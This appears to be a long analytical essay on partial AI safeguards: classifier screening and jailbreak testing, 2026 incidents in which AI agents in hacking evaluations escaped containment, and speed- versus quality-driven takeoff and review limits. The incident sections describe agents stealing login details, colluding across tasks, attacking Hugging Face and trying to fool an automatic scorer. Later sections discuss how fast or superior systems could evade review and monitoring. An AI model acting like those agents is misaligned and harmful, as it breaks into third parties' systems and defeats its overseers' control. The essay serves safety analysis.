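| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The 1% figure is Anthropic's estimate for one of its larger models. The refusal figure comes from a month in which the company ran the system alongside real traffic. Fewer than 1% of the exchanges that reached the second stage ended in a refusal. If the first stage had refused every exchange it flagged, it would have refused one in eighteen, which few customers would accept.

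The screen itself has to use little compute, as an intermediate version shows. Its first stage was a separate model that used about a third as much compute as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the compute needed to run the second stage on everything, and the screen accounted for more than three-quarters of that total. With a screen that uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, the total is about 5.5%. This is about an eighth as much, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

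The evidence of better protection is weaker than the evidence of lower cost. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with 13 in 695,000 on a system of the older design. If the two were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the new one would still occur about 15% of the time. Experts outside the testing programme also found universal jailbreaks for the intermediate version, though they needed much effort and automated tools. The comparison of refusal rates somewhat overstates the new system's advantage, because the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic when Cunningham and colleagues measured it themselves.

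Even so, the classifiers show that a developer can run a costlier check on a small share of traffic at very little overall cost. They also give an idea of how much added cost developers will accept for safety. Cunningham and colleagues write that the first version's overhead and refusals limited its practical use, so an added cost of 107% would probably be unacceptable.

But Anthropic's screening is easier than Gooen's would be, because the classifiers look for a few subjects that people can define in writing, and the evidence is in the conversation itself. Whether a database migration is dangerous, by contrast, depends on what the database controls, which may not appear in the instructions.

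### Tests that reached real organisations

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into real organisations' systems during tests that both companies had treated as contained. The tests measured hacking ability, which developers want to know before releasing a model.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers three of the four break-ins discussed earlier, which a configuration mistake made possible. They involved six of 141,006 test runs. In each, the model's task was to break into an invented organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In the most serious case, a model took login details from a real company and reached a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, and the model used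 stolen login details to get further into a security company's network. In the third, a model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real. The two organisations that Anthropic had contacted by the time of the report hadn't noticed anything.

The OpenAI incident was much larger. The company was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of them communicated through an internal service meant for downloading software, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Many had been given impossible tasks by mistake and were looking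 for a way to fool the automatic scorer.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, they took login details and limited internal data, copied four private code repositories and gained administrator-level access to a group of servers. They also broke into OpenAI's research systems. OpenAI didn't connect its tests with the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public.

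Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. They did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report.

Neither company had classed these tests as high-risk. OpenAI calls its tests "routine testing", and Anthropic writes that a test containing only fictional scenarios "may appear to be low-risk". Both had switched off safeguards used in their released products to measure what the models could do. Some of the riskiest tasks therefore had less protection than an ordinary customer's request, the reverse of what Gooen proposes.

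Better protection would not necessarily have cost a hundred times as much. In later experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software from its ordinary products could make agents more than a hundred times less likely to attack infrastructure during these tasks. Using them in the test might have hidden the ability OpenAI wanted to measure, but monitoring would not have hidden it. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made this judgement after the breach, when it knew what to look for.

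### Could anyone have recognised these tasks?

A simple rule requiring stricter treatment of every hacking test run without the usual safeguards would have covered both companies' incidents. Such tests are probably a small part of a developer's work, so the rule would be practical even if most of the tests it covered were harmless.

OpenAI could also have looked for tasks that no model had ever solved. These were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of those that agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Agents that worked longer were also more likely to join in. A screen based only on a task's subject would have missed both signs.

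But some of the early signs came from tasks that hardly anyone would have called dangerous. On 8 May an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using linked files, which it couldn't open without internet access. It tried and failed to break into the internal software service to get online, but by 26 May other agents had succeeded. A screen that flagged hacking tests would not have flagged the spreadsheet task.

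People also misjudged the signs they saw. A screen that flags the right task achieves little if the person who receives the flag lets the task continue. On 27 June a security alert led OpenAI's staff to an ExploitGym test, and they decided it didn't need to stop. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that an internal team had noticed agents exchanging messages and using the internet in late May, but that the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant this activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings the company missed or failed to act on.

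### What counts as a "top" task

A commenter on Gooen's essay asked whether the "top" few per cent of tasks meant the riskiest tasks or those that the most capable models carry out. The commenter also pointed out that developers already run classifiers on every prompt and control their strongest models more tightly than their small ones. Gooen replied that he meant tasks where reliability matters most, such as work on a company's main database or, even more so, a nuclear weapons programme's database. He said existing classifiers mainly refuse openly hazardous requests.

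He ranks tasks by what is at stake, but a task with lower stakes can have a larger expected loss if it goes wrong far more often. Ranking by stakes would also have put the hacking tests near the bottom, because the companies and secrets in them were invented. The danger came from what the agents could reach if the containment failed. A better ranking would account for an agent's abilities and its possible routes to other systems, as well as the purpose of its task.

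Gooen recognises that risk may be spread across so many tasks that nobody can concentrate the safe systems where they are needed. He doesn't expect this if developers make a decent effort, but says he could be persuaded otherwise. The spreadsheet task is some evidence for the objection, as are the dozens of other incidents that, according to The Decoder, METR has documented across all the major AI companies. However, a count of incidents doesn't show how much of the serious risk lies outside a few kinds of task.

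Agents can also carry risk from one task to another. At OpenAI, agents working on separate tasks shared stolen login details and attack methods, so an agent on an unimportant task could help another reach an important system. Guarding only the important tasks then isn't enough, just as one account without multi-factor authentication can expose a whole network. A misaligned model might also learn which tasks get only light checks and misbehave there. Gooen's suggestion of confining critical work to a small, restricted area is a partial answer, but it depends on barriers that agents can't get through, and agents got through OpenAI's barriers in July.

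Since the incident, OpenAI has tightened the isolation of high-risk work, which now runs behind two separate layers of network controls and has no direct internet access. It is also extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and aims to cover every task in which a model can use tools. Such broad monitoring costs more than protecting only the riskiest tasks, but it gives OpenAI a chance to catch an agent that turns to hacking during a task that seems low-risk, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

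## Partial safeguards when AI progress comes from speed and when it comes from quality

The kind of monitoring OpenAI is extending works only if someone can follow what an AI system is doing in time to stop it. A future system might be hard to follow because it works too fast or because its plans are too clever for reviewers to judge. Partial safeguards work much better against the first problem than the second. Nobody has yet had to control a system far beyond human ability in every area, so most of the figures in this debate are guesses.

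### Speed, numbers and quality

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three ways an AI system could far surpass people. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of the relevant chapter, a speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together and is best at jobs it can split into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, even if it is no faster than people at ordinary tasks. The summary compares its advantage over people to the advantage humans have over other animals.

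The three forms help with different tasks. Someone who works ten times as fast can find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one would. Neither extra speed nor extra people will help much if nobody involved can understand the question.

A takeoff is a period in which AI systems go from about human ability to far beyond it. It is speed-driven if the systems mainly come to think faster than people, and quality-driven if they mainly come to think better. A real takeoff would probably be a mixture, and one kind can turn into the other, since Bostrom thought any form of superintelligence could eventually lead to the others. For example, a system that is merely fast could design a cleverer one. A limit on speed therefore has to cover the system's AI research as well as its other work.

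### What six tenfold gains could buy

In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses how much AI progress comes from speed and how much from quality, though he warns that the piece is more speculative than his usual work. He measures progress in effective compute, which counts a better algorithm as if it were extra hardware, so an algorithm that gets the same performance from a tenth of the computation is a tenfold gain.

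He guesses that each tenfold gain could allow three times as many copies of a system, running 1.25 times as fast, with about 1.2 standard deviations more ability. The standard deviation here measures how much ability varies among people in a profession. In a field of two million people, someone one standard deviation above the median ranks about 300,000th, and someone five above it would be slightly better than the best person in the field.

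Greenblatt starts from the point at which a company could remove almost all its human AI researchers and slow down by less than 5%. If the company then went as fast as possible, his median guess is that it would make six tenfold gains in the first year.

| | At the start | After six tenfold gains |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
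| Equivalent number of human workers | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability in most research fields | about 1 standard deviation below the best people | about 6 above them |

The figures are rounded. Six multiplications by 3 and by 1.25 give about 15 million copies at 190 times human speed.

Speed changes least in this estimate, growing fourfold from 50 times human speed, while the number of copies grows a thousandfold and ability rises from just below the best people to far above them. A safeguard that could cope with the initial speed might need only modest strengthening by the end of the year, but one that relies on people understanding the work would face a new problem within months. If the six gains came at even intervals, the systems would overtake the best people in most research fields in under two months and be four standard deviations above them after about eight.

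There is little evidence for the figure of 1.2. GPT-4 used perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, and scored roughly one standard deviation higher on exams such as those for American law schools. Later OpenAI models improved by similar amounts on programming and mathematics contests. All these comparisons fall within the range of human ability, and Greenblatt accepts that extra ability might bring much smaller benefits not far beyond that range.

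He thinks the systems in the right-hand column would probably be uncontrollable by methods like today's. If developers strictly limited speed and scale, and the systems were only four standard deviations above the human range, he thinks they might "just barely be controllable". People would have to audit much of the work, the systems would have to do much less work, and some steps would have to wait for human responses. If a company instead went as fast as possible, with little will to control its AI systems but strong security against human intruders, he gives it perhaps a 10–20% chance of avoiding the worst security failures. These are one researcher's intuitions, but they help distinguish limits on speed and scale, which people could impose by running fewer copies more slowly, from a limit on ability, which would mean not building the better system.

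### How far automation has got

AI research has not reached Greenblatt's starting point, but AI systems do a growing part of it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (August 2026) gives examples of partial automation. AI systems have found better ways to train neural networks, designed a faster method of multiplying matrices, helped write the code for new AI systems, and run experiments to improve them. Leading companies increasingly talk about having an AI system do more of the work of building its successor. In another example, Anthropic's automated researchers developed fixes for ten known alignment failures.

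These examples are good evidence that AI can help with AI research, but weaker evidence of how much faster the research is going. Suppose that AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all, and people do the rest at their usual pace. The whole job then goes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − a)

If AI does half the work, progress can at most double. The limit is five times as fast when AI does 80% of the work, and a hundred times at 99%. So a company whose AI systems write most of its code may speed up only modestly if people still choose the experiments, or if each experiment takes weeks. The formula also implies that most of the acceleration would come near the end, as the last few human steps disappear. A modest speed-up in 2026 could therefore be followed by a very fast takeoff or by none.

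*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is theoretical and doesn't predict which will happen. It allows for cases in which the gains quickly die out.

### How delays work against a faster system

If a system thinks *s* times as fast as a person, a hold of *t* days gives it s × t days of its own time. A one-day hold on an action therefore gives a system running at 50 times human speed 50 days to think.

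Reviewers can still gain from this trade, even though it sounds bad for them. If a system is only fast, a person could have made its plans with more time, so another person can follow each step. Reviewing a plan can also take less time than making it, just as an editor can read in a day a report that took two months to write. The hold keeps the action from taking effect until someone has reviewed the plan.

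Review also sets a limit on the system's pace. Suppose that a step would take a person *w* hours, that reviewing it takes a share *c* of that time, and that the system must wait for approval before it starts the next step. The system spends w/s hours working and cw hours waiting, so its pace compared with a person's is

w ÷ (w/s + cw) = s ÷ (1 + cs)

If reviewing a step takes a tenth as long as doing it by hand, the results are as follows.

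| Speed of the system | Pace with review | Share of speed given up |
|---|---|---|
| 5 times human | 3.3 times human | 33% |
| 50 times | 8.3 times | 83% |
| 200 times | 9.5 times | 95% |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 99% |

The reviewed work never goes more than ten times as fast as a person's, however fast the system becomes. The reviewers set the pace and can slow the work further by taking longer.

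But the safety tax rises with the system's speed. At 200 times human speed, a developer who reviews every step gives up 95% of what the system could do, and a competitor who reviews nothing has a twentyfold advantage. Reviewing only one step in ten would raise the pace to about 67 times human speed, but the developer would then have to choose which steps to review, and a screen for risky tasks can miss some.

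Limits on speed need to be paired with limits on the number of copies, because many copies can produce more work than people can review. At the same one-tenth ratio, a company would need 100,000 full-time reviewers to check the work of Greenblatt's million worker-equivalents without slowing it down. After six tenfold gains, it would need 400 million, more people than live in the United States. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack relied on AI to read the agents' transcripts for much the same reason.

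A hold also delays the system's actions without slowing its thinking. If the system is trying to get around the reviewers, the 50 days' worth of planning it can do during a one-day hold may help it more than the extra day helps them. Running it on slower hardware, or suspending it while people read its proposal, avoids giving it that planning time. Either measure is stronger than a hold of the same length in calendar days, although a slower system with enough time may still find a way around a barrier.

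A small test from 2024 shows how much slowing a system down can weaken it. The experimenter had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, play the strategy game StarCraft II through text descriptions against the easiest built-in opponent. The model normally took about six seconds to respond. The experimenter added increasingly long delays and ran ten games at each setting.

| Added delay, as a share of normal response time | Games won out of 10 |
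|---|---|
| None | 10 |
| 100% | 10 |
| 200% | 9 |
| 300% | 7 |
| 400% | 2 |
| 500% | 0 |

The slowed model still chose sensible actions, according to the experimenter, but they came too late to stop attacks.

This shows very little about controlling an advanced AI system. Slow players are bound to do worse in a game that keeps running while they think. Ten games per setting is also a small sample, and seven wins are compatible with a true win rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. More importantly, the test varied only speed, not the quality of the players, and nobody in it had to judge whether another player's plan was safe.

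### When there is no time for a repair

A partial safeguard is most useful if someone can address the risks it leaves. In the five-cause example, removing causes A and B left decades to find cheaper ways to remove the other three. That calculation depends on a fixed risk per calendar year. If the risk instead comes with each piece of work, and AI systems do 50 years' work in one year, the 63% chance of disaster within 50 years becomes a 63% chance within one year.

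AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares the problem to stopping a car. The car travels some distance before the driver reacts and more while it brakes, so even perfect brakes can't prevent a crash if an obstacle is too close. People keep technologies safe by noticing problems while they are small, understanding them and changing course, all of which takes time.

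Greenblatt's figures allow a rough estimate of the reaction distance. Suppose people need six months to notice an omitted danger, agree on its cause and fix it. He puts the ordinary pace of progress at about fifteenfold a year in effective compute, so by the time the fix is ready, the leading systems have about four times as much effective compute as the one in which the fault appeared. In his takeoff year, they have a thousand times as much, and the fix may no longer work on them.

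AI Impacts also lists objections to the argument. AI could help people detect and respond to problems faster, as well as speeding up the problems themselves. It isn't clear how much deliberate steering has contributed to civilisation's survival. The same worry also applies to many other technologies. The first objection seems the strongest, but it works only if people can trust the AI systems that detect the problems.

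*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* adds that faster progress can mean bigger jumps from one released model to the next. Society would then lose the chance to learn from the ill effects of moderately powerful systems. The paper lists possible remedies, including enforced pauses at certain levels of ability and limits on how much ability may increase per month.

Its mathematics gives some reason to expect pauses to help. Many models of a takeoff assume that ability A grows according to

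dA/dt = kAʳ

Growth is exponential if r is 1, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date if r is above 1. But real AI systems take time to build and test their successors, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the curve can't become vertical unless this generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. A minimum interval between generations would therefore prevent the curve from becoming vertical.

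But a pause doesn't limit the size of each jump. Suppose a new generation comes every two months and each brings a tenfold gain, for a millionfold gain in a year. Requiring six months between generations would cut the year's gain to a hundredfold. But if developers used the longer interval to prepare thousandfold jumps, the year's gain would still be a millionfold, and people would have seen only two new systems instead of six. Pauses meant to guard against a quality-driven takeoff therefore also need a limit on the size of each jump.

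### Plans that reviewers can't judge

A longer hold helps only with flaws that reviewers are capable of seeing. Let *v* be the share of dangerous flaws in a system's plans that they would recognise with unlimited time. If they need about a day to find most of those, the chance that they catch a given flaw in *t* days is roughly

v × (1 − e⁻ᵗ)

Suppose reviewers could recognise 95% of the flaws in plans from a system that thinks faster than they do but no better, and only 10% of the flaws in plans from a system that thinks much better than they do.

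| Length of hold | Flaws caught, faster system | Flaws caught, better system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | 6% |
| 3 days | 90% | 9.5% |
| 1 week | 95% | 10% |
| 1 year | 95% | 10% |

A week's delay leaves 5% of the flaws undiscovered when AI progress comes from speed and 90% when it comes from quality, and delaying longer achieves almost nothing in either case. Adding reviewers also helps little if they all lack the same understanding, which is a common-cause failure. The bumpers plan has a similar limit for systems far above human level.

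In Go, for example, Greenblatt thinks the best program that developers could build today would easily beat the best human player from a billion Earths. A professional who studied one of its moves for a week would probably learn something, but might still not see the threat behind it. The professional would eventually find out by losing and could then play again, whereas a mistake with a real-world system could be irreversible.

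Some forms of review still work when AI progress comes from quality, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A computer can confirm each step of a formal proof even if nobody understands how the AI found it. Reviewers can therefore accept work from a very capable system if the task has a similarly reliable test. There is no complete test of that kind for a plan to reorganise a power grid or train a new AI model, and people would most want the extra ability for tasks like these.

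Reviewers could also refuse any plan they don't understand. This is probably the most reliable rule for very capable systems, but it rules out many of the plans that make them worth building. Restrictions on access don't require reviewers to understand a plan either, but they have to block every route that matters. A better thinker is more likely to find a route the designers missed, just as an attacker moves to an unprotected account. Help from weaker AI systems that people trust could raise *v*, though nobody knows how far.

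### Why partial alignment may not be partial safety

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think attempts to improve AI safety bit by bit will fail once systems become powerful enough. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, because skilled designers could in principle build an AI system that tolerates some errors. But they expect a partly aligned system, or even a mostly aligned one, to end in catastrophe. An AI system could behave well 95% of the time now, for many different reasons, and still not produce a good outcome once it is far more powerful.

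Yudkowsky and Soares's main reason is that researchers can safely study weak AI systems and correct their mistakes, but at some point developers will build the first system powerful enough that a failure can't be undone. That system will differ from the earlier ones in many important ways, and researchers would have to deal with all of those differences in advance. Yudkowsky and Soares think this would be very hard even in a mature science, and that it is wildly unrealistic to hope to do it with current AI systems, whose workings nobody understands well.

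Suppose that ten such differences matter, and that researchers have a 90% chance of handling each one correctly. The chance that they get all ten right is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35%

If the design can survive any two mistakes, the chance of success is about 93%. So the argument depends heavily on how much error the design tolerates, as well as on the number of differences.

Yudkowsky and Soares say their concerns don't depend on the speed of progress. They guess that machine intelligence has thresholds, but don't rely on this. In their book's fictional story, AI systems not far beyond human ability cause the catastrophe. Their argument instead requires that tests on weaker systems don't reveal enough about the first system that people can't correct, and that the first serious failure of such a system would be permanent. If failures remained small enough to survive, people could learn from them, as they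 did from road accidents.

The evidence so far gives the first premise some support. Anthropic's pre-release tests missed the behaviour behind its models' break-ins. But the automated researchers' best fixes kept working on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is encouraging, though 4.7 times is far less than the millionfold gain in effective compute in Greenblatt's year, and model size and effective compute are different measures. Nobody can test the second premise safely.

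### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky gave a related argument a mathematical form in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a fictional dialogue. An investor asks a computer security expert to give some tips to the head of a company building drones that trade goods by themselves. The company head isn't worried that anyone might trick the drones into giving away money. The investor hopes a little advice could raise the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10%.

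The expert replies that effort often multiplies the odds of success instead of adding percentage points. If the odds against the project are 1,000,000 to 1, tactful advice might improve them fivefold to 200,000 to 1, and the chance of success would still round to 0.0%. The same fivefold improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to about 47%.

The curve behind this argument is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

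where p is the chance of success and x measures how favourable the project's position is. Each extra unit of x multiplies the odds by about 2.7. Far below the threshold, one unit of effort raises the chance of success from about 0.2% to 0.7% (x goes from −6 to −5). Around the threshold, it raises the chance from 38% to 62% (x goes from −0.5 to 0.5). This is the blurred version of the threshold relation.

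The unit near the threshold adds almost sixty times as many percentage points as the one far below it. For somebody who thinks AI safety is at −6, a partial safeguard that doesn't change the basic approach is therefore close to useless. Raising the chance of survival by half a percentage point could still be worth a lot of money, but that money would be better spent on a project more likely to succeed.

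This argument is strong only for people who are confident about where they are on the curve. Suppose a developer can't tell whether x is −6, −3, 0, 3 or 6, and considers the five equally likely. One more unit of effort then raises the chance of success by an average of about 7 percentage points, and about two-thirds of that comes from the case where x is 0. A developer who is very unsure how hard the problem is should therefore still value partial progress. The pessimistic conclusion needs good evidence that success is far away. In the dialogue, that evidence is the company head's indifference to attackers, which the expert treats as close to proof that he will fail. The curve doesn't show whether leading AI companies resemble him.

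The curve also assumes that each unit of effort moves x by the same amount. Some measures might move a project much farther, such as a pause that gives researchers ten more years, or a method that lets them see what a model is planning.

### Replies about relative strength

Some AI safety researchers object to judging every method by how it would fare against unlimited intelligence. An unlimited attacker can beat any fixed defence, but real defenders improve too, so the outcome depends on the gap between the two sides. Although survival is all-or-nothing, a partial safeguard can still raise humanity's chance of surviving. Raising a civilisation's chance of surviving each year from 99.9% to 99.99% extends its average lifespan from about 1,000 years to about 10,000.

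These researchers also see practical drawbacks to planning only for a superintelligence. Nobody can test a defence against a system that doesn't exist, so researchers get little feedback and may overlook measures that would help with earlier systems. Computer security specialists rarely wait for perfect protection if a partial measure, such as multi-factor authentication, can make attacks unprofitable.

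The reply holds only if the gap between defender and attacker stays fairly small, which its supporters largely accept. They expect a system far more intelligent than all others to get past most restraints, so they want to prevent such a gap from opening. That seems feasible in a speed-driven takeoff, because limiting speed narrows the gap directly. In a quality-driven takeoff, the defenders would need AI systems of similar quality that they can trust.

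In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak argues that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence, because the harm it can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea, in his example, might have ruled the world 200 years ago with its present weapons, but stronger countries contain it today. Similarly, if many groups have superintelligent systems, and those working on defence have more computing power than those trying to do harm, society could keep roughly the balance it has now. Barak accepts that a single superintelligence bent on destroying humanity would succeed.

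His argument therefore depends on most of the powerful systems being aligned. If similar training gave them all the same hidden flaw, they wouldn't balance one another, because they could all fail at once.

It also works only if no single system gets too far ahead, and a fast takeoff makes that harder. A developer three months behind the leader has about half as much effective compute at the ordinary pace of progress, but only about a thirtieth as much in Greenblatt's takeoff year. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a wider gap between the leader and its rivals makes it more likely that one of them wins everything.

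### Handing the safety work to AI systems

Other researchers hope that people won't have to align a superintelligence themselves. People would instead align systems about as capable as the best human experts, then give those systems the work of making the next generation safe. Partial safeguards would have to be good enough only for the first of these systems, which humans might still be able to review.

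Speed then helps the defenders. Suppose a company at Greenblatt's starting point spends a fifth of its AI labour on safety. That is 200,000 of its million worker-equivalents, which do 100,000 researcher-years of work in six months. Each copy runs at 50 times human speed, so it also has the equivalent of 25 years to think a problem through. Theoretical work would benefit most, while experiments would still have to wait for computers.

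*Redefining Fast Takeoff* (2019) proposes measuring a takeoff by how much useful alignment work humanity can do between human-level AI and superintelligence, rather than by how many months pass. A takeoff of a few days could be well controlled if faithful simulations of people did years of research in that time. By this measure, a speed-driven takeoff is less frightening than its short duration suggests, as long as the fast systems are aligned with humanity's interests.

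Critics of handing safety research over to AI systems also question this premise. The first systems have to be trustworthy on open-ended work that people can't easily check, such as deciding whether a theory of alignment is sound. Current methods work best where good tests exist, so assuming they will produce trustworthy safety researchers means assuming that part of the alignment problem is already solved. And if the systems are powerful enough to do irreversible harm at the handover, they are already past the gap that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

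Barak has a different objection. He doesn't expect a clear interval between the arrival of expert AI researchers and the widespread use of powerful AI agents, because abilities improve unevenly and many companies will release systems at once. By the time an AI system can do all the safety research, similar systems may already be running important services. He also doesn't think a single discovery will make AI safe, since safety also requires monitoring, updates and other infrastructure that take time to put in place. He would rather devote a fixed and sufficiently large share of computing power to safety throughout.

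He supports using AI for safety work, and his objection weakens that idea less than it weakens the idea of a single handover. People might still keep up with the new dangers if safety work and other progress speed up together, but this requires safety research to benefit from automation about as much as the rest of AI research does. Some critics expect it to benefit less, because companies have stronger reasons to improve their systems' capabilities than their safety, and because improvements in capability are easier to see.

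An omission can also carry over from one generation of AI systems to the next. If the first AI systems that do research are misaligned in a way that nobody notices, they will help design their successors. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that one unaligned system could deliberately corrupt all its successors. Developers could reduce this danger by having systems from different companies, trained in different ways, check one another's work. The experiments on programming errors suggest that these systems would still miss some of the same errors, so people would also need to keep checking the parts of the work they can understand.
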